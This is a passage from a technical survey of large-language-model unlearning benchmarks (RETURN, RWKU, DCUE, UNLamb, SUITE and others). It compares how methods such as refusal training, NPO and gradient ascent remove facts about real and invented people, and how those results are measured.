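With an adapter, IDK+GD scored 0.46 on TriviaQA, close to the original 0.51, but its utility on the neighbours was still zero. Gentler training can apparently protect general knowledge without stopping refusals from spreading to similar people.

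### RETURN, where the people came from

Yuan and colleagues took their people from RETURN, though they cite its paper without naming the data set. Bae and colleagues later used the same data set to test CURaTE. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced RETURN in *Learning to Refuse* (2024). They collected names from PopQA, an existing set of factual questions about people, films, books and other subjects. They then looked up each person on Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers from the opening summary. After they removed faulty entries, 2,492 people remained.

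Llama 3 doesn't know all of these people well, so Liu and colleagues asked it every question and had another model compare its answers with the correct ones. They kept the 466 people on whom Llama 3 scored at least 80%. These people's Wikipedia pages averaged nearly twice as many views as those of the rest. An answer counted as wrong only if it contradicted the correct one. Yuan and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring the answer to imply the correct one, which is probably why the original model gets only 69% on their forget set.

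Liu and colleagues also tested refusal training on these 466 people, and it did much less harm. They asked the model to forget a tenth of them and used the rest as the retain set. With the ordinary retain loss, the model lost 90% of its accuracy on the forgotten people and kept 61% on the others. Yuan and colleagues used a different measure for their score of zero, but that can't fully explain the difference, since their model got none of the neighbours' questions right.

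The choice of neighbours is a more likely reason. Liu and colleagues drew retain examples from about 420 people and tested the model on different questions about the same people. Yuan and colleagues used 20 people for the retain term and tested on 20 others. A model trained to keep answering questions about hundreds of people is less likely to refuse by default.

Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments supports this. They matched the number of retain examples to the size of the forget set, so a smaller request also meant less practice at answering. With a KL retain term, refusal training kept only 23% of the model's accuracy on the other people when it had to forget 1% of the 466, compared with 52% when it had to forget 10% and 75% when it had to forget 20%. (The last figure flatters the method, because that model also forgot far less.)

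Their own method puts the person's name into the refusal, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." They also created extra examples by swapping the name in a question for another person's. If the new name belonged to someone in the forget set, the model learned to refuse; otherwise it learned to give the answer it would have given originally. When a tenth of the people had to be forgotten, the method raised the accuracy kept on the others from 52% to 68%, with about the same forgetting. But without a retain term, training on named refusals made the model refuse practically everything, whatever the name.

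### RWKU: a name and a model

In Yuan and colleagues' test, the method receives 400 ready-made questions about the people to be forgotten and another 400 about neighbours. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the developer only a model, a famous person's name and a one-sentence description to distinguish that person from others with the same name.

RWKU supplies neither the text to be forgotten nor a retain set (text used to preserve the model's other knowledge), for three reasons. Giving private or copyrighted text back to a model in order to delete it creates another chance for it to leak. A fact about a famous person may come from so many documents that nobody could find them all. A small retain set can also differ from the original training data in ways that distort the model.

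To choose the benchmark's 200 people, Jin and colleagues started from the polling firm YouGov's ranking of the most famous people of all time, matched the names to Wikipedia pages and took those with the most page views. They wanted people whom nearly any model would know, so that other researchers could use the benchmark without teaching the facts first.

To check this, they gave several models passages from the 200 people's Wikipedia pages and measured how often a model's most likely continuation matched the real text word for word, and what probability it assigned to the text overall. They repeated the measurements on little-read Wikipedia pages, on pages too new to be in the training data, and on C4, a large collection of web text used for pretraining. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model) all remembered the passages about famous people best.

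The check on individual facts was narrower. GPT-4 wrote more questions than were needed from the Wikipedia pages, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 could answer. Before any unlearning, Llama 3 scores 79.6 out of 100 on the finished test, while Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model scores 58.2, Llama 2 scores 53.8 and Phi-3 scores 51.8. A low score after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score from before.

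### A forget set the model writes itself

Most unlearning methods need text to train on, so Jin and colleagues had Llama 3 write about each person it was meant to forget. They told the model that it knew the person very well, asked for a short biography and repeated the request to collect many versions. One biography of the novelist Stephen King correctly gives his date and place of birth, his parents' names and his wife's name, but dates his first novel, *Carrie*, to 1973 instead of 1974.

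Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to make these biographies less likely. Refusal training needs questions, so the model wrote those too, and Jin and colleagues paired them with refusals. For DPO, they told the model that it didn't know the person and had it make up a biography, which served as the preferred answer. DPO in RWKU therefore teaches a model to invent facts, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' experiments it teaches the model to refuse.

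A self-written forget set is useful because it contains what the model can generate about the person, in roughly the words it would use. Jin and colleagues compared it with passages from Wikipedia, using gradient ascent. On Llama 3, the two produced almost the same amount of forgetting, with overall scores on the forgotten people of 41.9 for the model's own text and 41.4 for Wikipedia's. But the model kept more neighbouring knowledge when trained on its own text, scoring 79.0 against 68.1. On Phi-3, the self-written text removed much more about the forgotten people (21.6 against 42.2) but also slightly more neighbouring knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia passages contain a lot of material barely related to the person. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained for different numbers of passes on the two kinds of text. Other researchers have since questioned how well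 self-written text matches the knowledge stored in a model.

### What the model should forget about Stephen King

RWKU has 13,131 test items about the 200 people, of three kinds. Fill-in-the-blank items are Wikipedia sentences with a detail removed, such as the title of King's memoir about writing. Ordinary questions ask for a fact directly, such as his pseudonym. Adversarial items are designed to draw out a fact that the model seems to have lost, for example by asking in Spanish, offering several options, or describing the person and asking for the name. All three kinds are scored by ROUGE-L recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

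Another 11,379 items cover neighbouring knowledge. A model that has forgotten King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues found neighbours by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page and keeping the well-known ones, after a check by GPT-4. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the neighbours are other people, and the questions about them look just like those in the forget set. In RWKU, King's neighbours include films and other subjects connected with him, so the benchmark tests whether a method can separate knowledge by content as well as by name.

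That line is hard to draw, even for the people who wrote the test. One of the sample adversarial items for King is a question about who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, described in the item as an early influence on him. A model that had forgotten everything about King and nothing else would correctly answer William Golding and lose points for it. The conference version of the paper adds a quality check in which human reviewers found 99.1% of a thousand sampled items accurate, but an accurate item can still be in the wrong set.

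### The 2024 results on Llama 3

Jin and colleagues ran the methods on 100 of the people, unlearning one person at a time and averaging the results. The table gives the scores with full fine-tuning, except for "instruction only", which just tells the model to behave as if it had never heard of the person.

| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbours | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
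| Original Llama 3 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Instruction only | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

Judged on RWKU's questions alone, refusal training looks like the best of the trained methods. It cut the score on questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but on fill-in-the-blank items only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had been trained to refuse questions, but not to refuse to complete sentences. Scores on the neighbours also fell more on questions, from 85.3 to 45.6, than on blanks, from 95.6 to 86.9. So the model seems to have learned to refuse a certain kind of question while losing little of the knowledge behind it.

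Jin and colleagues' membership inference test supports the same conclusion. It measures the model's loss on passages about the forgotten person, which should rise if the model no longer recognises the passages. Refusal training lowered the loss slightly, from 226.7 to 222.7. Gradient ascent on biographies the model had written raised it to 258.6. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text raised it to 1,640.9, perhaps because the test passages resemble that text, but did not lower the question score any further.

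Refusal training raised the TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 59.3, which is surprising because the score on the same test fell by half in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in several ways. Jin and colleagues removed one person at a time, not twenty. Their TriviaQA prompt begins with several sample questions and short answers, which probably encourages the model to answer, and their scoring rewards brief replies. The same model's fluency on open-ended instructions fell sharply, so refusal training may simply have made its answers shorter.

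NPO was more even. It substantially lowered all three scores for the forgotten person, but it also lowered the score for neighbours from 90.7 to 72.6 and the TriviaQA score by 12 points. Some of its wrong answers kept the fact but changed the person's name. When asked which school Taylor Swift attended in the town of Wyomissing, the model named the right school but said that the pupil was the actor Taylor Lautner. It also gave Warren Buffett's year of birth correctly but called him Warren G. Harding, the name of a US president. ROUGE reasonably counts such answers as remembered, but they are also false statements about other people, which is the harm that Yuan and colleagues worry about with untargeted methods.

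The plain instruction produced more forgetting than any trained method, without changing the weights. But it also lowered the model's score on neighbouring knowledge by more than a third, and its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. On Phi-3, it lowered the overall score for the people to be forgotten only from 51.8 to 36.0.

Refusal training had no effect on Phi-3 (51.7 after training), while gradient ascent worked better there than on Llama 3. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the model and settings. The results also changed when adapters were trained instead of all the weights. With NPO on Llama 3, adapter training gave an overall score of 69.7 for the forgotten people and 86.7 for neighbours, compared with 26.2 and 72.6 when all the weights were trained.

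Jin and colleagues also trained only four consecutive layers of Llama 3 at a time. Training the earliest layers gave the best forgetting without harming the neighbours. The researchers suggest that the early layers may hold more of the factual knowledge, or that training there may distort the meaning of the person's name, so that the model keeps the facts but no longer connects them to the name. The second explanation would fit the answers about Taylor Lautner, though those came from a model that had all its layers trained.

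### Forgetting many people at once

Removing one person from a fresh copy of the model is the easiest version of the test. Jin and colleagues also tried removing groups of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people together, with fewer passes and lower learning rates to reduce the risk of collapse. Gradient ascent still began to ruin the model at 30 people. NPO and DPO couldn't remove the groups without also damaging knowledge the model should have kept. Refusal training was the most stable and had little effect on neighbouring knowledge.

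That last result and Yuan and colleagues' finding that refusal training ruined the model's answers to neighbour questions when they removed 20 people can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Half of RWKU's neighbour items are fill-in-the-blank sentences, which refusal training hardly affects, and many of the rest are about films and other subjects rather than people. Yuan and colleagues' neighbour questions are the worst case for a method that trains a model to refuse questions of a certain form. The lower learning rates in Jin and colleagues' group experiment probably also limited the damage.

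### RWKU in 2026

The results above date from 2024 and come from small models and simple methods. Researchers still use the benchmark, but often in an easier form. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and *Confess What You Know* (2026) test only the first ten people on the list, one at a time. Jin and colleagues ordered the candidates by page views, so these results may well be more representative of exceptionally famous people than of all 200. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) uses the first 100 and raises the problem that a model with web search can look up a public figure it has forgotten.

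Many researchers also drop the condition that the developer receives no text. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) keeps it and proposes a way for the model to generate better training material. In *RepSelect* (2026), by contrast, the method receives 801 passages about ten people to forget and several hundred about the next ten people on the list, to retain. *GONE* (2026) builds its retain set from RWKU's tests of general ability. A good score on those tests afterwards is weak evidence that the model kept its general abilities, because it was trained on material from the same tests.

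Some of the lowest scores now come from methods that don't change the model's weights. In *CAP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write a prompt for each question, which is given to the large model with the question. The small model earns a reward if its prompts lead to wrong answers or refusals on the forget set and to correct answers elsewhere. They trained it alongside Llama 2 and then used it with much larger models, including GPT-4.1, whose weights they couldn't access.

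They score RWKU's ordinary questions by the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, averaged over four measures. Their method lowered the score from 87.6 to 7.5 on GPT-4.1 and from 86.5 to 8.4 on DeepSeek-V3, while accuracy on MMLU dropped by less than one and a half points in both cases. Simply instructing the models to forget lowered the scores only to 69.8 and 77.2. On Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights they could also train, NPO lowered the score to 32.6 and their method lowered it to 9.4.

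These numbers aren't on the same scale as the 13.4 that refusal training reached in 2024. They also cover only ordinary questions, the format in which refusals look best. MMLU doesn't show whether the model still knows who starred in *The Shining*. The knowledge stays in the model, as it does with the filters for continual unlearning. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because removing the small model restores everything.

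Belieni and colleagues turned RWKU into a series of unlearning requests covering 20 people in five groups of four. They used a Llama 3.2 model that they hadn't fine-tuned beforehand. The forget sets consisted of RWKU's own questions, and the retain set consisted of questions about the 180 people who were never deleted. Utility stayed stable with their projection method, COP, but fluctuated or declined without it. NPO produced considerably more forgetting with COP than without it, at the same final utility. O³, the adapter that switches on for questions about deleted material, produced effective forgetting, but the model lost most of its utility, which O³ is designed to prevent. Most of the methods left utility slightly above the original model's, probably because the retain questions were used both for training and for half of the utility score. Yuan and colleagues avoided this overlap by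 testing on people outside the retain term.

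## What a real-world score leaves uncertain

After unlearning, a model might still score 13 out of 100 on RWKU's questions about a famous person. It could remember a few facts, or it could be making some lucky guesses and repeating some of the questions' wording. On TOFU, the model's score can be compared with that of the retain model, which never learned the facts being tested. RWKU has no such baseline because nobody can train a version of Llama 3 that never read about Stephen King.

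### A substitute for the retain model

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate unlearning without the retain model. It considers a developer who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on private data and then has to delete some of that data. The developer still has the open model, which wasn't trained on the deleted data, but it isn't a retain model because it wasn't trained on the rest of the private data either. The paper's method, distribution correction-based unlearning evaluation (DCUE), estimates the effect of fine-tuning on the rest of the data and subtracts it.

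First, a language model picks out the words in each true answer that carry the fact, such as "Historical Fiction" in the answer about Carmen Montenegro. Miao and colleagues checked 200 of these selections from the forget set by hand and found 97% correct. The tester then records the probability that the open model and the unlearned model each give to these words, and finds the largest gap between the two distributions, $D_{\text{forget}}$, as in the KS test.

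Next, the tester repeats the measurement on a validation set of similar questions that the developer never used for fine-tuning. Neither model has learned these answers, so the gap here, $D_{\text{val}}$, should reflect only the general effect of fine-tuning. The corrected gap is

$$D_{\text{corr}} = \max(0,\; D_{\text{forget}} - D_{\text{val}}),$$

and the final score is its p-value. If the gap is 0.50 on the forget set and 0.15 on the validation set, the corrected gap is 0.35.

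To test the method, Miao and colleagues drew 100 random validation sets of 400 questions each. They used each set to score both the target model and a real retain model, then compared the results with p-values calculated directly from the retain model. One of the 200 comparisons for Phi-1.5 was clearly off, and none of the 200 for Llama 2 were.

These are the two easiest cases, a model that has forgotten nothing and one that never knew the facts. The comparison doesn't show whether DCUE can correctly score a model that has forgotten half of them. The subtraction can also give a broken model a good score. By the triangle inequality, the unlearned model's gap from the retain model is at least its gap from the open model minus the retain model's gap from the open model. So even a perfect correction gives only the smallest possible gap. Suppose a model has collapsed and gives almost no probability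 to any correct word. Its gap from the open model will be similarly large on both sets, so the corrected gap will be close to zero and the score close to perfect. DCUE therefore needs to be reported with a utility score, as TOFU's forget quality does.

DCUE does have an advantage when unlearning requests repeat. When Miao and colleagues made a retain model unlearn other data, its forget quality on the original forget set changed by 0.63 with Phi-1.5 and 0.54 with Llama 2, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its DCUE score didn't change.

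Six unlearning methods scored barely better on DCUE than no unlearning. On the largest request with Llama 2, the best method, SimNPO, scored $2.7 \times 10^{-42}$, and the target model, before unlearning, scored $3.9 \times 10^{-51}$. SimNPO's score is nearly 700 million times higher, but by the formula for the p-value, the gap was only about 9% narrower. Other researchers have got NPO to pass TOFU's own test on Llama 2, so the training in these runs may have been too light.

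None of this helps test whether Llama 3 has forgotten Stephen King, because no earlier version of the model was trained without text about him. Miao and colleagues limit DCUE to fine-tuning data because, they argue, pretraining data are mostly public and rarely lead to deletion requests. But Maini and colleagues' typical case is a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article, which is public and very likely part of the pretraining data.

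### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

When the training data are unavailable, the developer also has to guess what to delete. *Confess What You Know* distinguishes between two errors the developer can make, which are leaving facts the model knows out of the forget set and including facts it never learned.

To see what each mistake does, the researchers took fifteen TOFU questions about each of twenty authors. They trained a Llama 2 model on the answers to ten of each fifteen and asked for only five of those ten to be deleted. In a second run, they added the five answers left out of training to the request. The table gives the probability of the correct answer before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

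| Facts | Before | Request covers five known facts per author | Request adds five unknown facts per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

In the first run, the facts left out of the request became less likely, but barely more than facts about other authors did, so the drop came from general damage to the model rather than from forgetting the person. Someone whose deletion request lists only half of what a model has learned about them should therefore expect the other half to stay.

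Adding unknown facts barely improved the forgetting of known ones and did much more harm to everything else. The paper explains this with a standard approximation. If $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, $g_D$ the gradient on some other data and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on the other data by about

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle.$$

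The damage depends on how closely the two gradients align, and the gradient for unknown facts aligned far more closely with the gradient for the retained authors.

The size of the gradient probably matters as well. Gradient ascent lowers the score of an answer token with a force proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.005 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.995 and 0.90, or 180 times as much, for an unknown token with a probability of 0.10. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model doesn't know. NPO's brake doesn't prevent this at the start, because it compares the model with a reference that didn't know the answer either. The loss Klochkov used on MUSE would avoid the problem, since its force is proportional to $p$.

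The researchers then measured how well a forget set that a model writes itself matches the model's knowledge. They used RWKU's procedure to have a TOFU model write about the twenty authors, and GPT-4o compared the result with the 400 answers the model had learned. Their own procedure, CONFS, prompts the model five times for everything it can recall about a person. GPT-4o splits the replies into single facts, and the model is prompted again for missing details, such as the year of a book. CONFS then turns each fact into a question, has the model answer it five times and drops the question if the answers contradict the original fact too often. It keeps false claims that the model repeats consistently, because users would still see them.

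| Forget set | Items | Learned facts covered | Items that match a learned fact | ROUGE after GA: forgotten / other authors | ROUGE after NPO: forgotten / other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned answers | 400 | 98% | 98% | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 16% | 26% | 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| CONFS | 300 | 38% | 43% | 0.37 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.62 |

About three-quarters of the items from RWKU's procedure matched nothing the model had learned. The matching rule was strict, since a single item had to cover a whole TOFU answer. In more than half of CONFS's misses, the forget set contained at least part of the answer. The same rule applied to all the self-written sets, so their ranking should still be right.

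With CONFS, both gradient ascent and NPO made the model forget more. Gradient ascent also did far less harm, while NPO did about the same amount. A better match can't be the whole reason, because the answers the model had actually learned match almost perfectly, yet using them led to less forgetting and more harm than using CONFS. Size may also play a part, because if each run made the same number of passes, the set from RWKU's procedure led to more than ten times as many updates as the one from CONFS.

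On real people, the improvement nearly disappeared with gradient ascent and NPO. For the first ten people in RWKU, CONFS lowered the score on questions from 0.065 to 0.060 with gradient ascent and left it at 0.080 with NPO. These people are among the most famous in the benchmark, and most of what a model writes about them is probably true and well remembered, so there was less mismatch to repair. Refusal training improved more, from 0.525 to 0.368, although the score on neighbours also fell, from 0.529 to 0.488. The form of the training questions may explain the larger improvement. For Donald Trump, for example, RWKU's procedure produced a question about his most significant achievement as president, while CONFS produced one about his date of birth, which is much closer to the test questions.

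### Rare and popular facts

A famous person's details appear in thousands of documents, and an obscure person's perhaps in one. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, built a benchmark called UNLamb to test whether this difference affects forgetting. Its 11,600 questions come from PopQA, which also supplied RETURN's names, and are ranked by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page each month. One forget set contains the least popular 5%, 10% or 15% of the facts, and another contains the most popular. The model should retain the facts that are in neither set.

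Before any training on these questions, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters had a ROUGE score of 0.54 on the most popular 15% and 0.05 on the least popular. Borisiuk and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on all 11,600 answers, so that it knew nearly everything. These are the ROUGE scores for the 10% forget sets:

| Method | Rare facts to forget | Facts to keep | Popular facts to forget | Facts to keep |
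|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GA+GD | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more collateral damage. The table supports this only in part. GA+GD and RMU removed less of the popular facts, but gradient ascent and NPO removed much more of them. The extra damage in those two runs could come from the extra forgetting.

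A fair comparison of the damage to the facts meant to be kept needs runs that forget about equally much, and the experiments on the 15% sets include such a pair. At the highest learning rate, NPO lowered the score on rare facts to 0.05 and left the facts to keep at 0.19. At the next lower rate, it lowered the score on popular facts to 0.06 and left the facts to keep at 0.22. The damage was therefore about the same, and the popular facts needed a lower learning rate. Results for Google's Gemma, with seven billion parameters, fit the original claim better. Gradient ascent lowered its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Popularity may well matter, but the direction of its effect seems to depend on the model and method.

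The fine-tuning also makes the comparison less clear. Llama could answer hardly any of the questions about rare facts until Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned it on them, so the rare half of the test is more like TOFU than a test of knowledge from pretraining. The popular half mixes knowledge from pretraining with the effects of fine-tuning.

The low score of 0.05 is relevant to the people likely to ask for deletion. Maini and colleagues expect requests mainly from people whom the training data rarely mention, whereas Jin and colleagues chose famous people for RWKU. A high score on RWKU is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work for rarely mentioned people.

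The model may have learned nothing about many of those people. A developer who writes twenty questions about such a person and trains against all of them would damage the model to remove facts it never learned, which is the second mistake described in *Confess What You Know*. The cases worth testing are obscure people about whom a model has learned one or two facts. UNLamb contains some candidates. If Llama could answer 5% of the 1,750 rarest questions before the fine-tuning, a tester could try to remove those nearly ninety facts from the original model.

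### Facts that follow from other facts

The fictitious writers in TOFU are connected to few other facts, whereas a real person has a birthplace, a nationality and relatives, each connected to further facts. A model may therefore be able to use or reconstruct a fact about a real person that it no longer states. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions that require two or more steps.

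One of their examples concerns Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. Suppose a developer makes a model forget his citizenship. The chain is

$$\text{Louis Joseph} \xrightarrow{\text{citizenship}} \text{France} \xrightarrow{\text{continent}} \text{Europe}.$$

Suppose a model was supposed to forget that a man was a citizen of France, and it no longer says France when asked for his country of citizenship. The tester then asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. To work this out, the model needs the fact it was supposed to forget and another it should keep, that France is in Europe. If it answers Europe, it may still know that he was a French citizen. It may also have guessed from his name, which a model that never learned his citizenship could do too.

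A model can also infer the deleted fact from other facts it still knows. If it knows which city Joseph was born in and which country that city is in, it can make a good guess at his citizenship, even if training has completely removed the fact itself. The only way to prevent this is to delete some of the supporting facts as well.

Qian and colleagues took facts from MQuAKE, a data set based on the public database Wikidata, and wrote 500 questions of each of six kinds. Besides chains like the one above, some questions apply a general rule to a case, use another name for the same person, or ask what two people have in common. Others rule out one candidate and ask for the remaining one, or reason backwards from a consequence that is false. For each kind, they report the percentage of the model's original accuracy that unlearning removed. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1:

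| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 31 | 27 |
| Task vectors | 59 | 64 | 35 | 28 |
| RMU | 22 | 33 | 81 | 11 |

NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions, but the model still kept almost three-quarters of its accuracy on backward ones. No single type of question was hardest for every method. Elimination questions exposed the most remaining knowledge after gradient ascent, whereas RMU did very well on elimination questions and badly on direct ones.

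Some of these differences may have little to do with the deleted facts. An elimination question rules out some answers, which makes guessing easier. A model fails a chain question if it gets either step wrong, so general damage to the model lowers accuracy on chains more than on direct questions. This might explain why gradient ascent seems to do better on chains. Asking the same six kinds of question about facts that the model should keep would help to distinguish general damage from forgetting.

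*GONE* also uses Wikidata, and trains each method only on direct questions. It then tests paraphrases, inverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject, and chains of two or three steps, such as from a film to its director to the director's country to that country's capital. With NPO on Llama 3, ROUGE fell from 0.93 to 0.37 on direct questions and from 0.89 to 0.59 on chains, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 on inverse questions. So the model had mostly stopped answering the direct questions but could still name the subject when given the answer.

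*GONE* proposes a method, NEDS, that adds a loss to preserve related facts while NPO removes the target. It cut ROUGE to zero on direct questions and chains and to 0.28 on inverse questions, while the score on retained facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. But *GONE* picks retained facts that are easy to separate from the target. Each must be of a different type, and its answer must be more than three links away from the deleted one. For example, a model that has to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize has to remember where he was born. RWKU has no such rule, and there NEDS lowered the score on neighbours from 90.7 to 57.7 and the score on the forgotten people from 79.6 to 50.9. *GONE* attributes this to neighbours that are entangled with the target, as most real knowledge is.

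### Where forgetting should stop

Tests that count "Europe" as a leak imply that a model meant to forget Joseph's citizenship should also forget his continent. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower goal: the model should forget a short list of facts, however anyone asks for them, and keep everything else, including other facts about the same subject.

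They call this an asymmetric generalisation problem. The model has to forget a few facts, however a prompt is worded, while keeping a practically endless number of others, of which training can include only a tiny sample. The developer therefore has to choose examples of both kinds that show the model where the boundary lies.

Their benchmark, SUITE, has four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each has 25 facts to forget. One is that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question asks for the number of seconds, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question asks how long after liftoff the January 1986 disaster happened, without naming the shuttle. Each question comes in fifteen wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten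 only if no wording gets the model to reveal it.

The facts the model should keep fall into sixteen tiers, from closely related ones, such as Challenger's first flight, to distant subjects. Other questions resemble a forget question only in form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or have only a word in common with one, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.

Peleg and colleagues first trained a small Llama 3.2 model on simpler data about the Challenger disaster, with only direct questions in the forget set. After RMU, direct questions recovered 4% of the facts, direct and indirect questions together recovered 80%, and reverse questions recovered 100%. For NPO, the figures were 16%, 28% and 92%. Accuracy on the closest tier of facts the model was meant to keep fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with RMU. Some of the damage affected how the model handled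 the word "Challenger" itself. When asked which letter in the word is the first to appear a second time, the NPO model answered C instead of L.

With training on SUITE's own data, which includes reverse questions and near neighbours, the share of facts that at least one question could draw out fell from 96% to 12% for NPO but stayed at 100% for RMU. Some of the apparent weakness of methods on other benchmarks may therefore come from poorly chosen training examples.

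The reverse questions probably overstate what the models remember, because the answer to all 25 is the same topic. A model that keeps any association between shuttle accidents and Challenger could answer them all correctly without knowing any details. Counting a fact as remembered after one revealing answer adds to the overstatement, because three kinds of question with fifteen wordings each give a model 45 chances to reveal it. If the model guessed right only 2% of the time, independently on each question, it would still fail on 60% of the facts.

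A model that refuses never guesses, so this scoring suits methods that train refusals, such as Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++. When they used it to remove the four topics one after another from the Llama 3.2 model, the share of facts that at least one question could draw out fell from 95% to 3%. Accuracy on the facts to keep fell only from 53% to 52%, though on the nearest tier it fell from 44% to 39%. A model that had never read about the four topics would probably score above 3% on the facts to forget, because it would try to answer and some of its guesses would be right.

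## How the three settings differ, and what carries over between them

Peleg and colleagues deleted four topics one after another from a model that had learned about them in pretraining, so their test is both real-world and continual unlearning. The two can overlap because "fictitious" and "real-world" describe where the model's knowledge came from, while "continual" describes when the deletion requests arrive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the group that built PCH, also separates the timing of requests from what the model has to forget.

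"Real-world" can mean that the content is real or that the model learned it in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues classify 18 benchmarks on both points. In 11 of them, the tester first fine-tunes the model on the material, and five of those 11 use only real material. MUSE is one of the five, so *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images, groups it with TOFU as a test of fine-tuned knowledge. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines invented and real documents and fine-tunes a model on all of them.

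| Source of the knowledge | One request | Requests in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material, taught by fine-tuning | TOFU; LUME's stories and invented biographies | TOFU as a series; PCH; ICU-Bench |
| Real material, taught by fine-tuning | MUSE; LUME's real biographies | MUSE in four batches |
| Pretraining | RWKU; Yuan and colleagues' test on 20 people | RETURN in stages; RWKU in five groups; SUITE's four topics |

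Qiu and colleagues list 31 papers that used TOFU and three that used RWKU, so most of what people believe about unlearning methods comes from the top left of the table.

The settings also differ in what the tester can compare the model with and what the method has to work with:

| Setting | Source of the knowledge | Standard of comparison | Data given to the method | Failure it can reveal | What it can't show |
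|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Fine-tuning on invented facts | A retain model | The exact forget set and the rest of the fine-tuning data | Damage to neighbours; facts that survive in other words | Whether the method works on knowledge from pretraining |
| Continual | Usually fine-tuning | Earlier models in the series, sometimes a retain model | One forget set at a time and a retain set that may shrink | Damage that builds up; old deletions that fail | Whether repetition or the total amount removed did the damage, unless one large request serves as a control |
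| Real-world | Pretraining | The same model before unlearning | Text or questions written for the purpose, or only a name | Refusals and errors that spread to related real knowledge | How a model that never learned the facts would answer |

A benchmark doesn't necessarily test for every failure that its setting could reveal. Xu and colleagues point out that MUSE measures the model's utility after each request but doesn't retest whether the first batch is still forgotten.

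### From invented authors to real people

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking of methods can stay the same when the source of the knowledge changes. IDK+AP kept the most utility on both TOFU's 10% task and the 20 real people, followed by ME+GD, then GA+GD and NPO+GD, with IDK+GD last.

But all of these methods did worse on the real people. ME+GD kept 97% of the target model's utility on TOFU and 80% on the real people, while NPO+GD kept 74% on TOFU and 34% on the real people. Some of the drop may come from the change of model or the stricter utility test.

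### Knowledge editing on both kinds of fact

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used the same models for both kinds of knowledge. They asked whether knowledge editing, which normally replaces an outdated fact with a new one, could also be used for unlearning. If the new answer is "I don't know", the edit amounts to a deletion.

One study compared four unlearning methods with five editing methods on both pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, it used the 217 questions about real authors and world facts that TOFU normally uses to measure utility, and targeted the answers to 40 of them for deletion. For fine-tuned knowledge, it used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, and targeted the answers to 20. The two strongest editing methods were WISE, which stores edits in a separate set of weights, and AlphaEdit,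 which restricts each change to directions that should not affect protected knowledge.

Their summary score is

$$S = 1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}} + \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}},$$

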